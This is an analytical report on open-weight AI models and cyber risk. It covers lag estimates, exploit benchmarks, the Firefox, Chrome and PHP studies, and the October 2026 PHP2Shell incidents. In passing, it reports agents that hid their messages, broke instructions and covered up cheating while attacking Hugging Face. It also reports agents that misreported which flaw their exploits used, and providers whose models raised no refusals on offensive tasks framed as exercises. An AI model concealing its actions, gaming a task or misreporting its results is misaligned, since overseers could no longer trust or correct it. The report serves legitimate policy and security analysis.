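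Supporters of open weights also disagree about whether open models should match the best closed ones. AI Frontiers calls for open models at the frontier, because users of weaker ones would still depend on the owners of the best. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, is comfortable with open models largely because they lag behind closed ones, and has called a delay of 6 to 18 months a "total blessing". Both positions can support publishing today's open models, but a longer lag makes them safer and less effective at spreading power.

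### How much evidence a restriction needs

AI Frontiers puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict open models. Governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if its risk is unacceptable and no measure with fewer drawbacks would address it. A model's refusals are one of several barriers to misuse. Banks block suspicious payments, security firms close vulnerabilities, and suppliers control the ingredients of weapons, all of which still work when a model's safeguards fail.

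On this account, risk depends on how likely and how bad a harm would be, and on how confident anyone can be in those two estimates. AI Frontiers considers that confidence low, citing the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which found that experts disagree widely about loss of control and that it is unclear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

The argument for giving uncertain risks less weight is open to question. Suppose officials think publishing a model is equally likely to add nothing to the yearly chance of a national blackout or to add two percentage points. Their best estimate is an increase of one percentage point, the same figure they would use if careful measurement had shown exactly that increase. Discounting the first estimate because it is uncertain would treat a lack of knowledge as evidence of safety.

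Requiring confidence in a risk estimate before acting on it makes more sense as a rule for governments, since otherwise a tiny chance of enormous harm could justify banning almost anything. New evidence is also most likely to change uncertain estimates, so it can be worth learning more before taking a step with large downsides. Whether that favours publishing the weights or waiting depends on which choice is easier to reverse.

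In August 2025, AI Frontiers could say that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but that claim is hard to defend for hacking after Mythos. The essay's threshold may still be right, though there is now more evidence that models cross it.

Lawfare has argued for waiting and measuring how many zero-days each new model finds, how severe they are, whether the number is rising, whether vendors fix them, and what older and open models can find. These figures would be useful, but they only cover flaws and fixes. A government deciding whether to restrict open weights would also want to know what outages and losses attacks had caused, and which models the attackers used.

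### Lambert's prediction

Lambert has been more open than most about how his view depends on events. He is not neutral, since his newsletter signed the July letter, but he has published his doubts along with his claims.

*Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in Interconnects on 9 April 2026, argues that weights alone are not enough for an attacker, who also needs the software tools around the model and the hardware to run it. For a model the size of Mythos, the article's guess is about 100 high-end chips and $10,000 a day, which far fewer people can afford than can download a file. People also called open weights extremely dangerous after GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, the article notes, and both waves of fear passed. It takes the worry about Mythos more seriously because weaknesses in computer systems are real and present, and it concedes that hacking might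 turn out to be a "red line" above which publishing a model becomes morally grey.

The cost argument has weakened. Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that a smaller version of the model combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. An attacker can also use a hosting company, which spreads the cost of running a model over many customers. Links accompanying *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026) show that some companies rent out open models with the refusals removed.

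Lambert made his boldest claim in Interconnects on 6 October, writing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos in April. He thought a leak would have caused more incidents and been bad for society, but that it would have been an acceleration rather than a step change. He argued that GLM-5.3 had since reached the level of Mythos. Anthropic's own tests partly support this comparison: GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, and the preview version of Mythos in 56. Anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3 for over a month, and Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. He added that his opponents had in effect made a falsifiable prediction, that current open models would cripple computer infrastructure and cause harm of a kind not seen before.

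A run of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) checked what his opponents had said. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the fallout from such abilities spreading could be severe. Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos, which Lambert considered more reasonable. Only Wiblin's remark comes close to the prediction Lambert described, and it gives no date or scale, so it is harder to test than the word "falsifiable" suggests.

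He largely stood by his claim, but said he was nervous about it and was no expert on hacking. He now thought the word "fine" understated what was coming for anyone who had not expected a period of turbulence. He expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it handles software. He distinguished between technology companies having to work extra hard and public infrastructure going down. He took reports that emergency security teams were strained as a sign that the system was working.

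Lambert would be wrong if attackers used an open-weight model to shut down power, water or hospitals across a region, and investigators concluded that they could not have done it without such a model. He would also be wrong if, even without a single disaster, losses from ransomware rose to several times their earlier trend and stayed there, including among organisations that patch promptly. A rising count of vulnerabilities would not refute him, since he predicts one. Another theft from a cryptocurrency exchange would not refute him either, because he considers such thefts a poor indicator in an industry that has always suffered hacks. It would be hard to establish a model's role in an attack, because attackers seldom reveal which model they used.

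His claim about April needs a different test. GLM-5.3 appeared about four months after the Mythos announcement, and during those months Glasswing members were using Mythos to find and fix flaws. A quiet September after that work can't show that April would have been quiet without it. One test would be whether GLM-5.3 could have exploited many of the flaws that Glasswing members fixed in widely used systems before August. If it could, a leak in April could have been far worse than the release in August, and the calm autumn would be evidence for delaying releases.

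### What a few quiet weeks are worth

Lambert's opponents say that the absence of a disaster so far proves little, and they are right about slow-moving dangers. If open models of this strength caused an average of one disaster a year, at random times, the chance of seeing none in the first five weeks would still be about 91 percent. Someone who began undecided between that rate and no danger at all should lower their estimated probability of the danger only from 50 to about 48 percent. If the feared rate were one disaster a month, the chance of five quiet weeks would be only 32 percent, and someone equally undecided should drop to about 24 percent. Five weeks without a disaster is therefore evidence against predictions of immediate collapse, but hardly any evidence against trouble within a year or two. The early weeks may also be the least informative, because criminals need time to build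 new tools into their work.

Mowshowitz wrote on 29 October, in *AI #192*, that security testers and well-meaning researchers had carried out most of the important recent hacks, which is why there had been no major damage. He thinks this won't last. Lambert's side can reply that defence should work this way, with well-meaning researchers finding flaws first, and that more of them will do so if access is wide. If criminals began to exploit a growing share of flaws before anyone had reported them, that would favour Mowshowitz's view.

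### Who pays for the turbulence

Lambert's "fine" refers to society as a whole. The company that publishes a model gains customers or influence, and the people who run it save money. Much of the harm falls on others who did not choose the risk, and most of them will not share in the savings. They include clinics that lose their records and the volunteers who maintain free software, who Baloo notes are already overwhelmed by vulnerability reports.

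A supporter of open weights can answer that restriction also disadvantages people who had no say in it. The many organisations outside Project Glasswing did not choose to wait while 200 others searched their code with Mythos. That is a fair reply, but losing an advantage isn't always as bad as being harmed. A better reply would be to pay for the repairs. If faster patching is the remedy, somebody has to fund the maintainers and help small organisations update. The July letter asks policymakers for computing power, datasets and evaluation tools, but not for money to fix software, and the signatories do not promise any.

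### Why loss of control seems speculative to some of them

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* gives a detailed version of this scepticism. Its two authors come from debates about environmental catastrophe and say they have no special expertise in AI. They think a prediction of disaster should spell out each step leading to it, and that doing so usually shows that new risks resemble old ones.

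They apply this to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which hid their messages, broke instructions and covered up cheating. They attribute this behaviour to training and test conditions rather than to any will of the agents' own. Training had rewarded undetected cheating, and OpenAI had then given the agents impossible tasks, huge computing budgets and a poorly secured test environment, with the usual safeguards switched off. They find no clear evidence of such dangerous behaviour in commercial models with reasonable safeguards, and worry that talk of extinction distracts from what people will deliberately do with AI.

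They may well be right that the system breaks into other computers because training rewarded it for doing so, but that doesn't make the behaviour harmless. The reassurance about safeguards doesn't apply to open weights, because any user can remove them.

Others think the evidence has changed. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #194* that several forecasters shortened their timelines in November, after METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a report on how much AI was speeding up AI research. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, said there was a material risk of an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz thinks people have revised their forecasts too far. When sceptics call the risk speculative, they mean that these are still expert judgments rather than observed events.

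### The next model

Any evidence that GLM-5.3 did little harm may not apply to more capable models. In October its competitor Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, promising the weights by 4 November. Lambert notes that it scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely watched index, though about 20 points below it on a test of scientific work. The further a new model goes beyond earlier ones, the weaker a record of harmless releases is as evidence that it is safe. Because publication is permanent, one mistake is enough to cause lasting harm.

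Defenders' models will improve as well, and Lambert expects the surge in vulnerabilities to level off eventually as people work through the old flaws. That would help maintained software more than abandoned programs and old equipment, and developers will keep making mistakes in new code.

Some people in this camp already accept a check before weights are released. AI Frontiers would, if necessary, require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation first, share the findings with government testers and document their reasons for publishing. This is close to the testing Amodei asks for, but a developer could still publish the weights after a worrying result if it explained why it thought the benefits were greater.

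## How well open-weight models build exploits

Lambert's claim that GLM-5.3 has reached the level of Mythos is partly right. On one test of exploit writing, the two models score about the same. In long attacks and against unfamiliar targets, the best closed models are still well ahead of the open ones.

### How many months behind

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the capability lag, or how many months the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones on the same tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

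The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw, breaking into a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest usually take a specialist with at least ten years' practice. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every difficulty level as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February.

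The higher figure comes from a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A model must get through the network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, and AISI can't tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't sustain such a long plan. AISI trusts this comparison less because it has only a few simulations of this kind. Two newer closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly finished all 32 steps, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

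Open models' lower prices partly make up for their weaker performance. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run through one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs help only if the model sometimes succeeds, and V4-Pro did worse on the 32-step attack than Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model that was not among the best at hacking.

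*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also places the model level with Opus 4.6, using a different method, and calls it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers, and combined the results of several hacking tests into one estimate that accounts for the difficulty of each task.

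GLM-5.3 followed in August. On 17 September CAISI published an assessment of that model too, calling it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading American systems by around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for the same model, using Epoch AI's index of hacking tests.

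Part of the disagreement probably comes from April, when Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, so a four-month lag would match it to the frontier in late April, after the jumps, while a lag of six or seven months would match it to the frontier before them. A small difference in measured ability can move a model from one side of the jumps to the other.

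Suppose the best closed model scores 50 points in February, and the next to beat it scores 70 in April. An open model that comes out in August and scores 71 is four months behind. If it scored 65, it would be six months behind instead of four, because it would beat only the February model.

The measured lag also depends on the test. AISI's two estimates for a single model, one from short tasks and one from a long attack, differed by nearly three months. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model's abilities may therefore be especially uneven, with its best results on tests that resemble this practice. Z.ai's headline result came from such a test, CyberGym, which measures how well models find known flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent, ahead of Anthropic's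 Fable 5.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. All the estimates put the lag at less than eight months. An organisation that takes a year to replace an old system would not finish in time whether the lag is four months or seven.

### What an ExploitBench score counts

The comparison between GLM-5.3 and Mythos comes mostly from ExploitBench, a public test from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the programs inside web pages. For each flaw, a model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. It then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can.

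The test awards up to 16 "flags" for progress towards a complete exploit. A model earns some by reaching the faulty code and making V8 crash, others by reading and changing memory that should be inaccessible, and others by running code of its choice. CAISI reports the share of available flags that a model captures. Anthropic counted only complete exploits, which GLM-5.3 achieved in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 percent).

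An attempt that captures 10 of the 16 flags but stops short of a complete exploit scores 62.5 percent by CAISI's count and zero by Anthropic's. Mythos Preview scored 57 percent in CAISI's tests and 14 percent in Anthropic's. The difference in counting is probably why Z.ai's own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 is far higher than 12 percent. Comparing Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's figure for Mythos Preview would wrongly suggest that the open model is much better.

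By Anthropic's count, the two models are hard to tell apart. If they were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of six or more successes in 410 attempts more than half the time.

The 12 percent success rate is harder to interpret for an attacker who can keep trying, because it doesn't show how the successes were spread across the flaws. The 410 attempts amount to ten for each of the 41 flaws. If every flaw were equally hard for GLM-5.3, ten attempts at each would be enough to exploit about 30 of them. But the model would also have 50 successes if it succeeded every time on five flaws and never on the other 36, and then further attempts would not help the attacker.

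Anthropic also ran an internal test of 100 randomly chosen tasks that require a model to take control of the order in which a program runs its instructions. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 percent and Mythos Preview on 6 percent, while two other open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, succeeded on none, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Kumari reports that the older GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 also failed every task. There were too few successes to rank the models with confidence. If GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 were equally able and solved four tasks between them, GLM-5.3 would account for all four about 6 percent of the time.

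Other testers support the view that GLM-5.3 is a large advance on GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October that found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). CAISI, the Japanese institute and Epoch all found GLM-5.3 unusually strong for an open model, so that part of the case doesn't depend on claims by Anthropic, which competes with it.

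ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw, so Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown ones. In one session the model found several flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious page. The researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) concludes that the model significantly increases what malicious people can do, but that defenders can benefit too. These sessions are good evidence that an expert can find new flaws with GLM-5.3, but they can't show how much of the success was due to the expert.

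### Six versions of Firefox

Epoch's study of the patch gap comes closest to a realistic attack. Mozilla develops the Firefox browser in public, so a security fix can appear in the published code before the updated browser reaches users. In the past, turning such a fix into an exploit took a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could build exploits from such fixes quickly enough to matter. They designed the experiment to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, and gave the model only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. To succeed, the model had to build a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything.

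GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

The speed matters more than the price, because an exploit made from a published fix loses most of its value once people have updated. An exploit that would have been nearly useless becomes valuable if it is built fast enough. Lambert could still fairly call this acceleration, since experts could already turn fixes into exploits.

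The $1,000 figure excludes start-up costs. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox research, or about $17,000 for each of the six versions. That total includes preliminary tests and work on a realistic offline environment. A criminal might take less care than researchers do, but would still have to pay for trial and error. Once one person has a working set-up, others can copy or buy it, and their cost would be closer to $1,000.

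The six successes were also not independent of one another. A flaw that GLM-5.3 worked out from a fix was not always enough, because Firefox has further protections that stop a partly successful attack from reaching the user's files. Every exploit against the most recent versions also relied on the same second flaw, which nobody had published. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. An attacker who started in November would need to find a replacement, so the success rate on the next six versions would probably be lower than six out of six.

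On the other hand, the need for a second flaw makes the result stronger evidence of skill. GLM-5.3 had to diagnose crashes, abandon approaches that didn't work and join several stages together, which is much harder than reading a fix and spotting what changed.

The experiment also did not require modifying the model. Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 through Z.ai and other providers, described the task as a security exercise, and encountered no refusals. An attacker who did the same would not need to own expensive chips or know how to remove safeguards. The providers could in principle have monitored and blocked the requests, but none did.

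Ament and colleagues don't claim to know whether open-weight models will help attackers or defenders more. They want developers to keep security fixes private until the fixes are ready to ship, and to move them from test versions into the finished product faster. Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly, which may still be too slow when an exploit takes less than two days to build.

### Chrome, Windows and Linux

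Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although Ament and colleagues spent about $100,000 on them too. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, since better prompts or a stronger open model might have succeeded. But the failure helps show the limits of an ExploitBench score, because a model can score well without escaping Chrome's "sandbox", an enclosure that keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. V8 is only one part of Chrome, and an attacker who takes control of it is still inside the sandbox.

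*Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company XBOW, working with AI, combined three flaws into a complete attack on Chrome in six days in August. Google paid them $250,000 for it through its bug bounty program. Dolan-Gavitt estimates that the same work would have taken a four-person team six to nine months before language models. XBOW's first attack of this kind took two months.

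The XBOW researchers split the AI's work on the exploit into parallel efforts with narrower goals, and dividing up such a problem takes skill. So the contrast with GLM-5.3's failure reflects the researchers' skill as well as the models. Separating the two would take another experiment, with the same experts using an open model.

Firefox and most of Chrome have public source code, which makes fixes easy to study. Windows does not, but its updates contain the repaired program. In an earlier study of n-days, Anthropic showed that Mythos could translate such a program back into readable code and study the fixes that way. Ament and colleagues haven't tested whether an open-weight model can do this. If open-weight models can't, people who use closed-source software have some protection from them that Firefox users lack, though Ament and colleagues expect the threat to grow as the models improve.

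A test by OpenAI gives an idea of how much the best closed models have improved since Mythos Preview. In mid-October OpenAI had an unreleased model look for flaws in Linux, the operating system behind Android phones and most cloud computing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that the model's agents found 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours, reproduced 1,724 of them, and built exploits for 948 distinct flaws. Each exploit gives an ordinary user of a machine complete control over it.

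The cost was $1,279 per exploit, close to what Epoch paid for each attack on Firefox. But OpenAI's model had to find the flaws itself, without a published fix to guide it. The exploits also differ in that they work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine, so an outside attacker would first need another way in.

In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them used a different flaw from the one the agents were supposed to exploit. This makes it harder to measure the model's ability or repair the right flaw, but those 20 exploits still worked and would be just as useful to a criminal.

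### Moving an exploit to a new target

An exploit that works on one machine often fails on another because the software version or settings differ, so someone has to adapt it. If open-weight models could do this reliably, people with little skill could attack a wide range of targets whenever a researcher published a working exploit.

*php2shell*, by the security company Hacktron, tests how well AI models can exploit two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 69 percent of the websites whose language can be identified. Hacktron gave five models the same working exploit and asked them to adapt it to a site running MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. The site was isolated from the internet but otherwise configured like a real one. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in three hours and 28 minutes, and GPT-5.6 Sol in six hours and ten minutes.

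None of the three open models succeeded. GLM-5.3 made the exploit work on its own machine but could not get it to work on the remote site, even after more than 20 hours. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never completed the first step of the exploit. Hacktron thinks this difficulty may be one reason the flaws had not led to mass break-ins by late October.

This was a small test, with one target and five models, and its result seems hard to reconcile with the Firefox study, in which GLM-5.3 built complicated exploits from scratch. Here it could not finish an exploit that somebody else had written. Preparation may explain much of the difference, since Epoch spent heavily on getting its set-up right. The type of target may matter too. A model that runs a browser on its own machine can inspect what happened after each crash and try again, whereas a remote server reveals much less about why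 an attempt failed. GLM-5.3's success on its own machine and failure on the remote one fits that explanation, though it doesn't prove it.

Kimi K3.1 Pro got less far than GLM-5.3 in Hacktron's test, although Ament and colleagues noted that Moonshot's early figures suggest it may be stronger at this kind of work. A developer's own figures and a single outside test are both weak evidence, so it is too early to say whether K3.1 Pro has narrowed the gap with closed models in hacking. General ability may not be a good guide to hacking ability, since K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, came close to the leading American models overall but solved none of Anthropic's 100 tasks.

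Hacktron says that almost all of the most prominent recent exploits, including XBOW's attack on Chrome, came from researchers with access to frontier models, and that it has seen nothing comparable from open models. This is useful evidence about which models the best researchers prefer, but weaker evidence about what criminals use, because they don't usually publish their methods.

### Attacks with many stages

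A working exploit gets an attacker only part of the way through an attack. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, tries to measure how well models do the rest in simulated networks based on real incidents. A model has to choose a way in, carry out steps that depend on one another, and recover when something fails.

GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, the best result the company has recorded for an open-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the model used its control of one application to reach internal services, then coordinated work across several machines and repaired its own tools when they broke. It refused none of the tasks. Counting a scenario as completed after a single success is a generous standard, though. One success in many attempts may be enough for a patient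 attacker, but only if the failures don't alert the victim.

Open models are improving quickly on Irregular's scenarios, from a low base. Kimi K3 became the first open model to complete any of them only in August, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. The best closed models are much further ahead on this kind of test than on ExploitBench. In separate evaluations with somewhat different scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed 12 of 12. Irregular saw closed models begin to make progress similar to GLM-5.3's with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3. That gap is roughly in line with AISI's finding that open models' lag is longer for long attacks.

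Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. A review of the successful runs showed that in about 80 percent of them, the model had drawn on code memorized in training. Sometimes that code gave it an early clue, and sometimes it supported a conclusion the model had already reached. Closed models also drew on memorized code.

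A model that remembers a program's original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. It can't find a real flaw that has been in the program for years this way, because the version it remembers has the same flaw. Tests with planted flaws may therefore exaggerate how well a model would find real ones. The problem is smaller in the Firefox study, because a real attacker would also have the published fix, and the model's knowledge of Firefox would be just as useful in a real attack.

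### What this means for unskilled attackers

None of these experiments tested what people without security training can do with GLM-5.3. The Firefox study comes closest, but the researchers who designed its set-up knew what a working exploit looks like, and they paid for the failed attempts. In Anthropic's test, the model built an exploit in eight hours for $20.40 with little human help, but the testers knew which two flaws to combine.

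A direct test would give two groups of beginners the same target and the same time. One group would have GLM-5.3, and the other would have a search engine and older open models. The difference in their success rates would measure the marginal risk for that kind of attacker. Without such a test, any claim about whether GLM-5.3 turns beginners into capable hackers is a guess.

In most of the tests, the testers did some of the attacker's work. ExploitBench supplies the flaw, Hacktron supplied a working exploit, and AISI's simulations begin after the attacker has gained access to the network. A beginner would have to do this work without that help, and would also have to notice when the model wrongly reported success.

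Most of the measurements don't cover how an attacker would deliver an exploit to victims. Epoch's malicious page harms nobody until people visit it, so a criminal would have to lure them there or break into a site they already use. An attacker also needs a way to profit from stolen files without getting caught. Exploits are often not the limiting factor. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports Google's finding that attackers had used only 0.23 percent of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026.

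The tests also provide little evidence about stealth. AISI notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders and that models face no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that tries hundreds of noisy approaches until one works could do well in such a simulation but be locked out of a well-run bank's network within minutes. It might do better against a small clinic where nobody monitors the alarms.

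Other features of the tests make open models look weaker than they may be in practice. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the models it tested, and CAISI did not test versions modified to remove their refusals. Attackers can spend months improving the tools around a model, and one success in 20 attempts may be enough for them. A failed test is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one. The attacks on Firefox prove that GLM-5.3 can build exploits in at least one set-up, but the failures on Chrome and MediaWiki don't rule out success with a different set-up.

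Experienced criminals probably stand to gain more at present than complete beginners. A criminal group may already know how to get into networks, move around in them and collect a ransom, but have nobody who can write exploits for new flaws. Such a group could afford $1,000 per attempt. A beginner lacks several other skills, and the tests give little reason to think that GLM-5.3 can yet supply them all.

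For such a group, the lag behind closed models may matter less than it seems. CAISI tested the closed models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off to measure their full capability. The public gets versions with those safeguards on, and the developers vet people who want fuller access. For a criminal who can't get past these controls, GLM-5.3 could be the best model available for writing exploits even if it trails the frontier by six months.

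## What attackers and defenders have done with the capability

In October 2026, attackers had models that could write exploits, newly published flaws to target, and tens of millions of unpatched servers. They made millions of break-in attempts, but investigators have confirmed far fewer successful ones. Some of the most visible disruption came from organisations that switched off their own websites as a precaution.

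Reports on AI and hacking often conflate disclosed flaws, attempts, compromises and harm. A disclosed flaw is one that someone has published, whether or not anyone attacks it. An attempt is a request or command meant to exploit a flaw, even if the target isn't vulnerable. A compromise means the attacker got in. Harm is what people or services lose as a result, such as stolen medical records or a ransom. More flaws and more attempts don't necessarily lead to more compromises, and one compromise can do more harm than a thousand others.

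### Two flaws in PHP

The computer scientist Vaishnavi Sundararajan writes in The Indian Express that security practitioners began calling the month "Black October" after several serious incidents within a few days. The most alarming were two PHP flaws that researchers nicknamed PHP2Shell.

When PHP runs out of memory, it stops what it is doing and jumps straight to its clean-up code. If it was partway through building a piece of data, the unfinished piece stays in memory and the clean-up code treats it as complete. An attacker can exploit this bug with a carefully crafted web request to run code on the server, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

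Sundararajan traces the suspicion that such an attack was possible to 2004, when nobody could produce a working one. Silcock's *Is this the new cyber normal?* (2026) reports that a 2024 audit found one of the two flaws. PHP's maintainers left it unfixed because they had bigger concerns, couldn't agree on a fix, and saw no way to exploit it. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

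Researchers using AI then found a way. According to Silcock, the Californian company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, used Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Three teams found the flaws independently in August and September, according to a law firm's briefing published by Legal 500. Both models Silcock names are closed, so withholding open weights would not have prevented these discoveries.

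In the PHP case, it is also hard to say whether the model sped up an exploit or made possible one that would not otherwise have been written. Calif's researcher was highly skilled and might have written it without a model, given enough time. But the maintainers had set the flaw aside for two years because nobody knew how to exploit it. Other projects probably have old warnings on file that a model could now turn into exploits.

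The researchers told PHP's maintainers privately, and those who knew were supposed to keep quiet until 22 October. On 20 October somebody posted the news on a programmers' forum. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026), the post gave the flaws' identifiers, a severity score and the planned date, but did not explain how the flaws worked. PHP brought the fix forward to 21 October. Silcock reports that the PHP Foundation later blamed two companies for revealing more. It blamed Calif for a video of its exploit in action, and the security company Chainguard for publishing repaired software about six hours early, which helps attackers much more than a rumour does.

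None of this explains an attempt that Amazon recorded on 17 October on one of the decoy machines it runs to attract attackers. Hacktron reports that Amazon doesn't know how the attacker had the details four days before the fix. There may have been an earlier leak, or the attacker may have found the flaws independently, as several teams of researchers had just done.

### Millions of attempts, few known break-ins

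Within hours of the news, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, saw hundreds of thousands of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell, and by 22 October it had seen millions, according to Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil*. A laboratory in Delft that watches decoy machines counted more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses by 26 October. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that only 171 of those addresses had gone beyond probing and were sending code or programs that install malware.

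The clearest compromises involved firewalls made by Palo Alto Networks, which have a web page for administrators that runs on PHP. On 26 October the security company Dream reported that attackers had combined PHP2Shell with a flaw in Linux to take full control of 24 of these firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, along with one internal server. Two of the firewalls belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. According to Hacktron, Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, said it had independently verified the attackers' tools and the results, and the company had little reason to exaggerate a break-in to its own products.

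Wiz, by contrast, had seen no PHP2Shell attack succeed from start to finish in its own data. Both findings can be true, since Wiz specialises in cloud systems and the attackers had targeted firewalls. On 23 October, Unit 42 linked a break-in at a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but two days later it said it couldn't confirm the link.

PHP2Shell is hard to use on many targets at once. The exploit depends on a server's memory layout, which varies with the version of PHP, its extensions and the website built on it. Operating systems also randomise this layout, and TechRadar's *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* cites this as the likely reason for the small number of breaches. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers, but he had deliberately chosen a set-up that favoured the attacker.

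Some defenders had better exploits than the attackers seem to have had. The security company VulnCheck built one that gets past the random shuffling. The chief executive of Trail of Bits, another security company, said that its unreleased exploit worked on ordinary servers under normal load. The flaws were therefore more dangerous than the number of break-ins suggests, and most unpatched servers were safe only as long as attackers struggled to adapt an exploit to them. In Hacktron's test, two closed models could adapt an exploit in hours, while three open models couldn't do it at all. If this difference explains why there were so few break-ins, what happened in October is evidence that the capability lag protects people, but it offers little reassurance about a stronger open model.

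Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* offers a second explanation, that crime has to be profitable. Stolen source code and customer data are hard to sell, and the thief risks prison, whereas cryptocurrency and access to AI services convert directly into money. If criminals were held back by a lack of profit rather than a lack of skill, a better open model would make less difference.

The most widespread known harm from PHP2Shell was the loss of access to websites and online services, which the disclosure and the leak caused without a successful attack. Government bodies across Europe, banks in Japan and hospitals in the Netherlands took theirs offline until they could install the fix, according to the Legal 500 briefing.

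Attackers also targeted other software that month. The table draws on Hacktron's record, which also covers a second GitLab flaw and a set of weak certificate keys that nobody is known to have abused.

| Flawed software | Fix available | Attempts | Known compromises | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | 21 October | Millions, the first on 17 October | 24 firewalls and one internal server | Services offline as a precaution |
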